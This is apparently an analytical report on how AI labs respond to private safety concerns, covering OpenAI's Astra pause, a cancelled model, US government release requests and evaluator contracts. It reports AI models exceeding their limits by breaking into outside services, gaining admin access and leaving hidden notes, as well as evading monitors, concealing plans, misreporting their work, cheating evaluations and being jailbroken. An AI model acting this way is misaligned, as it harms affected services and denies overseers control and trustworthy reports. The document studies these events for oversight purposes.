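The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Unlike a patch, it is a continuing expense. OpenAI says the security work also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and declared its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT customers would get access within days. A small group of testers got the strongest hacking features. For other customers, the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including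 work unrelated to security.

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tests without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task 56% of the time, and Astra never did. The pause can't explain all of the improvement, because some of it came from changes to the earliest stage of Astra's training. Although OpenAI had just spent weeks expanding its monitoring, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to.

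### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI has given more than one explanation for the delay. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Two weeks later a spokesperson said that Astra had slipped because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). OpenAI dates the two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident. The finding about Astra therefore accounts for only part of the delay, and the company has not said how much.

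The Hugging Face incident was public by 21 July and drew wide criticism. A group of safety experts signed an open letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development, so the later stages of the pause took place under organised public pressure. But OpenAI would have had to act even without the publicity. Its models had broken into another company, which knew about it, and into four other services. OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for about a week, and its AI agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that its staff did not know about.

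Internal evidence alone was not enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack, but on the same day another model from Astra's family obtained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems in a separate test.

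Staff departures also put pressure on OpenAI. Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, had left by mid-August, as had Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and two other senior figures in its safety work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. If that is right, OpenAI was partly responding to its own employees. Resigning quietly is a private way to apply pressure, but these departures were in the news, and Axios does not report why each person left. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to look careful and to launch quickly.

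The finding about Astra is more plausibly a private cause. Nobody outside the company had published evidence of the model's hacking skill before 7 August, and OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI acted within a day of reaching its conclusion. It also told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A lab that cared only about avoiding embarrassment could have run more tests until the result looked better, or kept quiet about a doubtful one.

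OpenAI has been less open about why it restarted. Its framework required development to stop until the company had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Critics call this circular because the company decides what counts as a Critical standard. In August OpenAI described the kinds of control it was adding but not how well they had to work, such as what share of dangerous actions the monitors must catch. It had already restored the long-running model on the same basis. Outsiders could not tell what the board's safety committee had checked for, even if it followed every procedure.

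This is a common weakness in the labs' safety policies, which describe in some detail the abilities that should trigger a response but rarely say what would justify going ahead again. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, but nobody can judge whether OpenAI took enough time without knowing the standards.

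### The cancelled successor

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In the Wall Street Journal, Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) traced the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised during internal testing.

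Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided, which makes both faults more dangerous, because people who leave a program to work alone depend on its report of what it did.

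This is the clearest case of internal safety staff stopping a release. The company's own researchers raised the concerns, OpenAI cancelled the launch, and the public apparently first heard of the faults along with the cancellation. The account comes from OpenAI itself, through an interview with Jain, and cancelling a launch for safety reasons makes a company look good after a summer spent explaining a break-in. But it seems unlikely that OpenAI invented the reason, because few companies would choose to tell business customers that their newest model lied about its work.

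Only about three months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite METR's finding that it cheated unusually often. The Hugging Face incident, the departures and the new rules on training came between the two decisions. OpenAI's researchers may have raised their concerns in private, but the same objection might have failed in June, before executives had learned in public what a badly behaved agent could do.

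The cancellation also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month, so customers already had new models to use. It expected its next models to be even more capable and planned to concentrate on making those safer. Skipping one version delayed the revenue from an improvement but did not leave OpenAI without a new leading model, as skipping Astra would have.

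### Earlier holds

Labs had held models back before, with much less explanation. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, saying it had spent more than six months making the model safer. It disclosed in GPT-4's system card that forecasters it had recruited thought another six months' delay would reduce the risk of a race between labs, but it did not wait. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude in March 2023, saying that its lead over public models had narrowed by then. Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but let the public try it only in a restricted app until early 2023. Its executives cited safety and the risk that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation.

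In all three cases the company or its executives explained the delay, and none of them described an objection that had changed a launch plan. The companies may have had other motives, such as unfinished products or, for Google, a profitable search business to protect. All three holds ended within four months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The cases suggest that a lab can delay a release without public pressure as long as its rivals also wait.

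### Formal channels for objections

An employee who thinks a launch is unsafe can try several official routes. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before a release, and staff can use an anonymous hotline. Since 2024, the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee has also had the power to delay a release. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Google DeepMind has an internal council that reviews projects for responsibility and safety.

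No public record shows that any of these bodies has stopped a release. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but published accounts attribute it to researchers and their tests, not to a vote by the advisory group or the board's committee. The group may have recommended the cancellation, or the executives may have decided before it met. A successful early objection would also leave little trace, because a lab can move an unannounced launch date.

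There is more evidence of official advice that failed. The well-being council voted unanimously against adult mode, and OpenAI told the council it would continue. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft eventually confirmed this to the New York Times. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published a letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

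OpenAI's new rules from the summer of 2026 give its staff more direct power. Under the 30-minute rule, the people on call must stop a training run or test if they can't explain an alert, and they don't have to persuade an executive first. Astra also had to pass a test of its behaviour before employees could use it. In 2025, when internal use attracted much less attention, Apollo had warned Anthropic against using an early version of Claude Opus 4 internally. The new powers of OpenAI's staff apply to work inside the company, and its leaders still decide whether to release a model.

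### Promises to pause

An employee who objects internally can use a written commitment to argue that the company is breaking its own rule, which is harder to dismiss than a personal judgement about risk. OpenAI's framework had that effect in August, when still-inconclusive evidence was enough to pause any work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules.

Anthropic weakened its equivalent rule in February 2026, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. In June it called for a worldwide pause instead. On 14 August it said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards set out in a 186-page report.

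Anthropic's argument has some force, since a careful lab that stops for a year might hand the lead to a careless one. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab can pause briefly without falling behind. It stopped some training for two weeks and held its largest run for longer while Anthropic carried on. It then released a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This doesn't show whether a lab could do the same after a six-month pause, and Freedman expects market pressure to limit how long such efforts last.

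During the pause, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wants the new version to cover training as well as release, so staff could cite it much earlier in a model's development. OpenAI could also drop the requirement to halt, as Anthropic dropped its own. An employee who objects to the next Critical model will have a stronger case if OpenAI keeps the requirement and publishes the conditions for lifting it.

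## Release delays requested by the US government

In June 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-5.6, this time because the White House had asked for a staggered launch. OpenAI released it to about 20 companies first and to everyone else 13 days later. Officials made the request in private, and OpenAI accepted it before the press found out. But by the time Sam Altman told his staff about the plan, the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models.

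### A month of previews

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced hacking capabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and would work with officials to choose those partners.

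According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI previewed the model to the government for about a month before the launch, including in meetings between Altman and the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the number to about 20.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested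 and approved it. Altman told employees in a memo that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The Information, a technology news site, reported on the memo on 25 June. The leak cannot have caused the staggered launch, because the memo already described it. The preview began the next day for companies using OpenAI's developer interface or its programming tool, Codex, while ChatGPT users had to wait.

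Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. Both accounts could describe the same process, since White House feedback on a name may be hard to distinguish from a veto.

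CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch (*Scoop*). OpenAI announced the launch date that night and released all three GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July.

### Whose decision was it?

OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request, and presented this as a voluntary step. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. It had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to release the model broadly within weeks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to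 Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*.

The White House denied having approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order, which Axios summarised as barring mandatory licensing of AI models.

The order's wording is narrower than that. Its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement, but another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export law, as it did to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Lutnick's language is also hard to reconcile with the official's. Writing about the return of Anthropic's Fable 5, he said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model,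 according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

Critics saw the requests as a licensing system without the usual protections. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was building a "backdoor licensing regime" out of powers meant for other purposes. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that the process had no consistent rules. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, a company that lost access to the market could not easily show that officials had treated it unfairly. A source defended the intervention to Axios, saying that GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos models and that the administration wanted to be sure such models had adequate safeguards.

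OpenAI might have staggered the launch without being asked. In the same announcement, it also said it was phasing the release because tests could not capture every way people might use Sol or combine it with other tools. It had previously used limited releases for hacking features. The government's influence is clearest in the small number of customers and the approval of each one, which OpenAI had not expected and openly disliked.

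### What changed between June and July

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another with the general release, so outsiders can compare its safeguards before and after the delay. The table draws on the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and the July card. The monitoring figures are the share of dangerous cases caught in OpenAI's own tests.

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | The public |
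| OpenAI's judgement of its safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |
| Success of OpenAI's best automated jailbreak after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Monitoring of biological cases | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Monitoring of hacking cases, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Monitoring of hacking cases, users' requests only | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Monitoring of hacking cases, the model's output only | 81.0% | 79.8% |

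The schedule changed far more than the measured performance of the safeguards. The safeguards got better at detecting dangerous hacking requests and slightly worse at detecting dangerous output. OpenAI does not explain these differences, which are small enough that they could have come from routine adjustments. Before the preview began, OpenAI had also finished the automated jailbreak search described in both cards.

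No public record shows that OpenAI altered any safeguard because of the US government's review. In the July card, OpenAI does not credit officials with any change. The card's section on hacking skills includes results from Irregular and UK AISI but none from CAISI, although the GPT-5.5 card included a CAISI evaluation. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing that needed fixing or reported a flaw that both sides kept secret.

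Some details appear only in the July card, including the statement that Sol has stricter safeguards against hacking. OpenAI is comparing Sol with earlier models, so the statement does not show that the company tightened the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI had already warned in June that they might interrupt legitimate work. By July it offered users an easy way to retry a prompt on a less capable model, which makes the restrictions less annoying without strengthening them.

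A better candidate is a change to Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme through which OpenAI places fewer restrictions on vetted security specialists. In July OpenAI said that individual members must turn on stronger account security to keep their access to its most capable hacking models, and that it was taking further steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions". Both measures would suit a government worried about foreign hackers. But OpenAI does not connect them to the review, and the June card refers readers to a separate announcement about the programme, so the rules may be older than the preview.

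The delay probably also made the release safer by giving private firms more time to red-team GPT-5.6, even if the White House's own review found nothing. The firms were still testing during the preview. If OpenAI had launched to everyone on 26 June, it would have fixed some of the problems they found only after the public had the model.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5, its most capable publicly available model, and to the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

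The letter did not give details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood from officials that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

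Anthropic complied, though it argued that the government should block unsafe models only through a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

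Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique, which Amazon had reported, according to Anthropic (2026). The company said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, so the classifier probably prevented little harm, and it may well block a larger number of innocent requests. The shutdown hurt Anthropic much more than the classifier did, because the company had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

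None of this counts as private engagement. A lab can decline to act on a concern raised in private, as OpenAI did with some of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. Anthropic could not lawfully keep serving foreign users while it argued its case, so its compliance doesn't show how willing it was to change. The order also didn't stay private, because Anthropic announced it the same day. The joint work on the classifier looks more like ordinary cooperation, but Anthropic did it while its best models were offline and the government controlled their return.

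### Leverage behind a polite request

The order also changed the position of any lab that received a request from the same government. Before 12 June, OpenAI might have treated a request to limit its customers as the start of a negotiation. Afterwards, it knew that the Commerce Department was willing to take a model off the market over a weakness its maker considered minor. Lutnick, who ran the department, was one of the officials discussing GPT-5.6 with Altman.

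OpenAI's decision fits the animal campaigner's rule of thumb that a company gives in when resisting would hurt it at least as much as complying. Complying limited the release to about 20 customers for 13 days and came with a promise of support for a wider launch if testing raised no concerns. Refusing risked an order like the one Anthropic received, which would have meant no customers for an unknown period. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a fight with the government would have been awkward to explain to investors.

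No public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI, and fear of an order does not fully explain its actions. The company had started working with officials on the release before Anthropic shut off its models. It also wanted to influence the framework the agencies were writing, which would govern its later launches, and officials could offer that influence without making threats. A charity that asked for the same two-week delay could neither block the launch nor help write the rules.

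The GPT-5.6 delay counts as a private change because the government's request came before any publicity about it. But it is poor evidence for someone without official power who is deciding whether to write to a lab. OpenAI released Sol despite METR's finding about the model's cheating, which suggests it would not postpone a flagship model for a university researcher who shared the government's worry.

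Government power mattered less for fixing safeguards than for delaying the launch. UK AISI cannot stop a release, but its reports on GPT-5.6 led to fixes because they showed OpenAI's engineers how each attack worked. Independent researchers can also explain how an attack works, though they usually have less access to the model.

A researcher could try to use the government's power by reporting a flaw to officials instead of the lab. The Amazon report suggests that this can be very effective but hard to control. Anthropic says the report described a borderline case, yet it led to a worldwide shutdown, a far larger result than a researcher who wanted one classifier improved would have intended. The outcome also depends on whether officials can judge technical evidence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts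 this work needs and called its approvals "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

Government requests can also reduce outside scrutiny. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, also made the September request to hold new models back from UK AISI.

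## How private successes become known

Almost every change described so far became public because somebody chose to reveal it. Labs, testers and disappointed advisers all have reasons to speak or to keep quiet, and those reasons affect which stories outsiders hear. The table lists the main ways such changes become public.

| Route | Who decides to publish | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' posts and system cards | The lab | Credit for openness, and a defence if something later goes wrong |
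| Reports by institutes and independent evaluators | The tester, usually within limits that the lab sets | Proof that its work is useful, which helps it raise money |
| Disclosure sections in research papers | The researchers | A more convincing paper |
| Press leaks | An insider, then an editor | The insider may stop a plan, and the editor gets a story |
| Court evidence | The parties to the case, and the judge, who can seal documents | A better chance of winning |
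| Memoirs | The author | Money, and a chance to defend their own conduct |
| Legally required reports | Lawmakers, who set the contents, though the lab writes the text | The lab avoids a fine |

Labs' own posts lean towards successes, and each lab chooses when to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts of the government testers' work in September 2025, just as California's legislature passed a bill requiring companies to disclose how they test for safety, as MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025) pointed out. Companies can cite voluntary disclosure as an argument against mandatory disclosure, but neither company gave the bill as a reason for publishing, and Anthropic had publicly endorsed it that week.

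Leaks reveal failures more often than successes, because people usually leak to stop something. Insiders gave the Wall Street Journal the warnings of OpenAI's well-being council after the company overruled it. Advisers who had won the argument would have had no reason to call a reporter, and might have lost influence by doing so. One exception is the memo about GPT-5.6, which leaked even though OpenAI had agreed to the government's request.

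Researchers who write disclosure sections have the most balanced motives, because their paper is stronger whether the lab fixes the flaw or refuses to. A fix shows readers that the flaw was real, and a refusal shows that it is still dangerous.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without any company's involvement and could write about freely.

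An evaluator that works privately with a lab may still criticize it publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, and METR still concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic revised that report during the review. METR published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its opinion differed between them. Outsiders rarely get such a dated record of a change, although the change was to a document about a model, not to the model itself.

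### Court files and memoirs

Lawsuits can expose changes that a company never meant to announce. In June 2025 the US judge William Alsup ruled in a copyright case that a group of authors had brought against Anthropic, and his ruling described how the company had collected books for training Claude. It had downloaded millions of pirated copies, but later became "not so gung ho about" training on them "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to get books another way. It then bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

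Legal worries inside Anthropic had therefore led it to start changing the data it used for an AI product about six months before the authors sued. The ruling does not identify the person who raised the concern. Other authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta over pirated books in 2023, so Anthropic's lawyers didn't need a private warning to see the risk. The company also kept its pirated library, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Anthropic had nothing to gain by publishing any of this, and without the lawsuit it would probably still be secret.

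Plaintiffs look for documents that make a company look bad, so court evidence usually reveals warnings that failed. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a child-safety case. Staff had objected to romantic chatbots that minors could use, and one employee wrote that they had pushed hard for parental controls but executives had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. The state probably did, but the messages are still evidence that employees objected in private without success.

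Few people have yet written memoirs of working at a frontier lab. Those who do will probably remember their own objections as more decisive than their colleagues would. A memoir can still be useful because it may contain dates and names that others can check.

### What OpenAI's contracts keep secret

Evaluators often know more than anyone else outside the lab about what changed before a release, but their contracts limit what they can reveal. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator may use its results in research and non-commercial publications only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, their outputs and whatever the evaluator discovers by using them. The terms are confidential too, so an evaluator cannot publish its contract to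 show readers what it has to leave out.

The definition of an unreleased model matters most. It covers every version and snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public when the evaluator wants to publish. Suppose an evaluator finds in May that a snapshot will explain how to forge a passport. The lab retrains the model and in July releases a version that refuses. The evaluator can publish freely about the July version, but it still needs approval to publish the May finding because that snapshot was never released. If the lab withholds approval, the public will not know that the model was improved.

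Failures are easier to expose. If the lab ignores the warning and releases the snapshot unchanged, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public version and publish the result without the lab's permission. It still could not reveal that it had warned the lab in May or what the lab replied, so the public would learn that the model helps forgers but not that the lab knew. The contracts therefore hide successes that happened before release and make ignored warnings look like ordinary discoveries.

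Some failures stay hidden entirely. An evaluator may find a model's behaviour alarming when its safeguards are removed, but cannot repeat that test on the public product. If an evaluator advised delaying a launch and the lab refused, there would also be nothing to retest, and the evaluator would need the lab's permission to say so.

One of the excerpts ends most confidentiality two years after OpenAI shares the information, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Some excerpts use "Supplier" for the evaluator and another uses "Researcher", so they probably come from different contracts, and the time limit may not apply to everyone. An evaluator with the limit could reveal in July 2027 what OpenAI shared in July 2025. By then customers would have little interest in the model, but the information would still help anyone studying how labs respond to warnings.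 The trade secret exception could weaken the limit considerably, because most fixes change a lab's training methods or the design of its safeguards, and a company might claim that both are trade secrets.

METR told readers of its GPT-5.6 review that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI seems to have used its powers lightly. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the review for confidential material and not for its conclusions, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the check.

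Sato, who works at METR, listed some of what its report on GPT-5 left out after OpenAI's review. The omissions included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch. Sato thought the review was reasonable and said the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. But the missing context could matter to a historian, because anyone trying to find out whether METR influenced the launch would want to start with the interim report.

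### Terms at other labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades AI companies on safety and surveys them about how they treat outside evaluators. The surveys are the best available comparison of the companies' publication terms for evaluators, though the answers are self-reported and some companies don't respond.

OpenAI's answers have become slightly more revealing. In the Future of Life Institute survey of July 2025, OpenAI listed several arrangements, from free publication about released models to summaries that it wrote itself. It had the final say over what went into its system cards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI gave much the same answer in 2026 but added that some findings stay internal because some evaluators prefer this, and gave some of CAISI's and UK AISI's testing as examples. So secrecy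 is sometimes the evaluator's choice. A government institute may have good reasons for it, such as not wanting to publish a method of attack, but its successes then go unpublished too.

Google DeepMind answered for Gemini 3.1 Pro that it publishes its own high-level summaries and has the final say over them, and it selected none of the options that let evaluators publish for themselves. Anthropic appears to have answered that evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction, and that it also writes its own summaries. Going by these answers, an outsider who improved a Gemini model has the least chance of making that public.

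In 2025 the Chinese company Zhipu AI described the most generous terms, saying that evaluators could publish without approval and that it had promised to reproduce an independent report without redactions. But it would not name the evaluators, so nobody could look for their reports. By 2026 the company had been renamed Z.ai and said it had not commissioned any outside testing before release.

In early 2026, METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their makers' control. The companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. They could still redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions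 about risk.

Each company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR found. METR offered this exit partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its main assessment. METR's confidentiality policy (METR, 2026) also limits the most sensitive facts, including which developer's unreleased model it is testing, to the researchers involved, who use codenames.

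SecureBio has tried to settle the terms of publication in advance by following AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redactions affect its conclusions. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, published alongside OpenAI's own account, found that the model beat every earlier one on three of four tests of biological knowledge. With its safeguards removed, the model also found a way past some of the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. A strict reading of OpenAI's contract would let the company withhold results like these, because they come from a version the public never gets. A standard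 like AEF-1 cannot override a contract, so it works only if evaluators refuse to sign terms that conflict with it.

### How long publication takes

Even when a private concern becomes public, it takes time. The table shows the time from the first private warning or request to the first public account of it for five of the cases.

| Case | Concern raised | First public account | Delay | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
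| CAISI's flaws in ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 6 to 10 weeks | OpenAI's post |
| UK AISI's reports to OpenAI | From May 2025 | 12 September 2025 | Up to 19 weeks | OpenAI's post |
| Whisper Leak | From June 2025 | November 2025 | About 5 months | Research paper |
| The well-being council's objection | January 2026 | Mid-March 2026 | 6 to 10 weeks | Leak |
| The US government's request on GPT-5.6 | By 24 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 | At least a day, probably under a month | Leak |

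The dates are approximate. UK AISI sent its reports over several months, so the wait for the later ones was much shorter than 19 weeks. Nobody has published the exact date of the White House's request.

All five delays are shorter than six months, but that is misleading because a delay can be measured only once a concern becomes public. The lawsuit against Anthropic took at least 16 months to reveal the company's change of mind about pirated books. An undisclosed warning from 2023 would lengthen the average by an unknown amount. Because of these delays, the second half of 2026 also probably looks quieter than it was. If a researcher wrote to a lab in October, the public might not hear about it until the spring of 2027.

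### A worked example

The routes by which private successes become known can badly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose people privately raise 100 concerns with AI labs and the labs act on 40 of them, for a true success rate of 40%. The table compares two hypothetical cases that differ only in what becomes public.

| | Successes that surface | Failures that surface | What observers see |
|---|---|---|---|
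| Mostly leaks and lawsuits | 10% of 40, or 4 | 30% of 60, or 18 | 4 successes in 22 cases, or 18% |
| Mostly labs' own posts | 50% of 40, or 20 | 5% of 60, or 3 | 20 successes in 23 cases, or 87% |

Although the labs behaved identically in both worlds, observers in the first would conclude that private engagement hardly ever works and might advise everyone to go to the press, while observers in the second would think that a polite letter nearly always succeeds.

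The size of the error depends on how likely a success is to surface compared with a failure. Observers see the true ratio of successes to failures multiplied by that factor. The true ratio here is 40 to 60, or two-thirds. In the first world, a success is a third as likely to surface as a failure, so observers see 4 successes for every 18 failures. In the second, a success is ten times as likely to surface, so they see 20 successes for every 3 failures. Collecting more cases does not help, because a thousand concerns reported in the same lopsided way would produce the same wrong percentage.

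Knowing the total number of concerns would help a little. If observers in the second world knew there were 100, they could reason that at least 20 had succeeded and at least three had failed, so the true success rate must lie between 20% and 97%. In the first world the range would be 4% to 82%. Both ranges contain the true rate, but neither is narrow enough to guide decisions.

Nobody knows how many private successes there have been at real labs, or how likely one is to become public. OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, but not how many it had fixed. The exceptions are the few engagements in which somebody counted every request, such as Whisper Leak, the shared caches and the gpt-oss review.

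### Two complete records from finance

For decades, large investors have privately asked companies to change, and a few have let academics read their files on these requests. The resulting studies show what a fuller record of private engagement with AI labs might look like.

Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach (1998), in *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations*, used letters from TIAA-CREF, a pension fund for American teachers and academics. Between 1992 and 1996, the fund wrote to 45 companies asking for governance changes such as more diverse boards and confidential voting by shareholders. Based on the letters, the researchers found that the fund reached an agreement more than 95% of the time. They also confirmed that at least 87% of the companies had taken steps to comply.

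More than 70% of the cases ended in agreement without a shareholder vote. Someone who counted only the public votes would have missed most of the negotiations and seen mainly those where private talks had not been enough, so they would have greatly underestimated how well private letters work.

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) found a much lower rate in *Active Ownership*, using the records of a large investor that had approached 613 American companies about environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. Of 2,152 attempts, 18% succeeded, and successes took about a year and a half on average. This 18% covers every attempt in the records, whether or not anyone outside heard of it, and matches the figure in the worked example only by coincidence. Success was more likely when the company cared about its reputation and had the means to make the change.

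The difference between 95% and 18% shows that knowing an engagement was private predicts little by itself. TIAA-CREF asked for specific changes that cost companies little, and it could put a proposal to all the shareholders if a company refused. The second investor raised a wider range of problems, some of them expensive to solve. AI labs also seem more willing to make easy changes, since they fix a reported bug within a day but rarely delay a launch.

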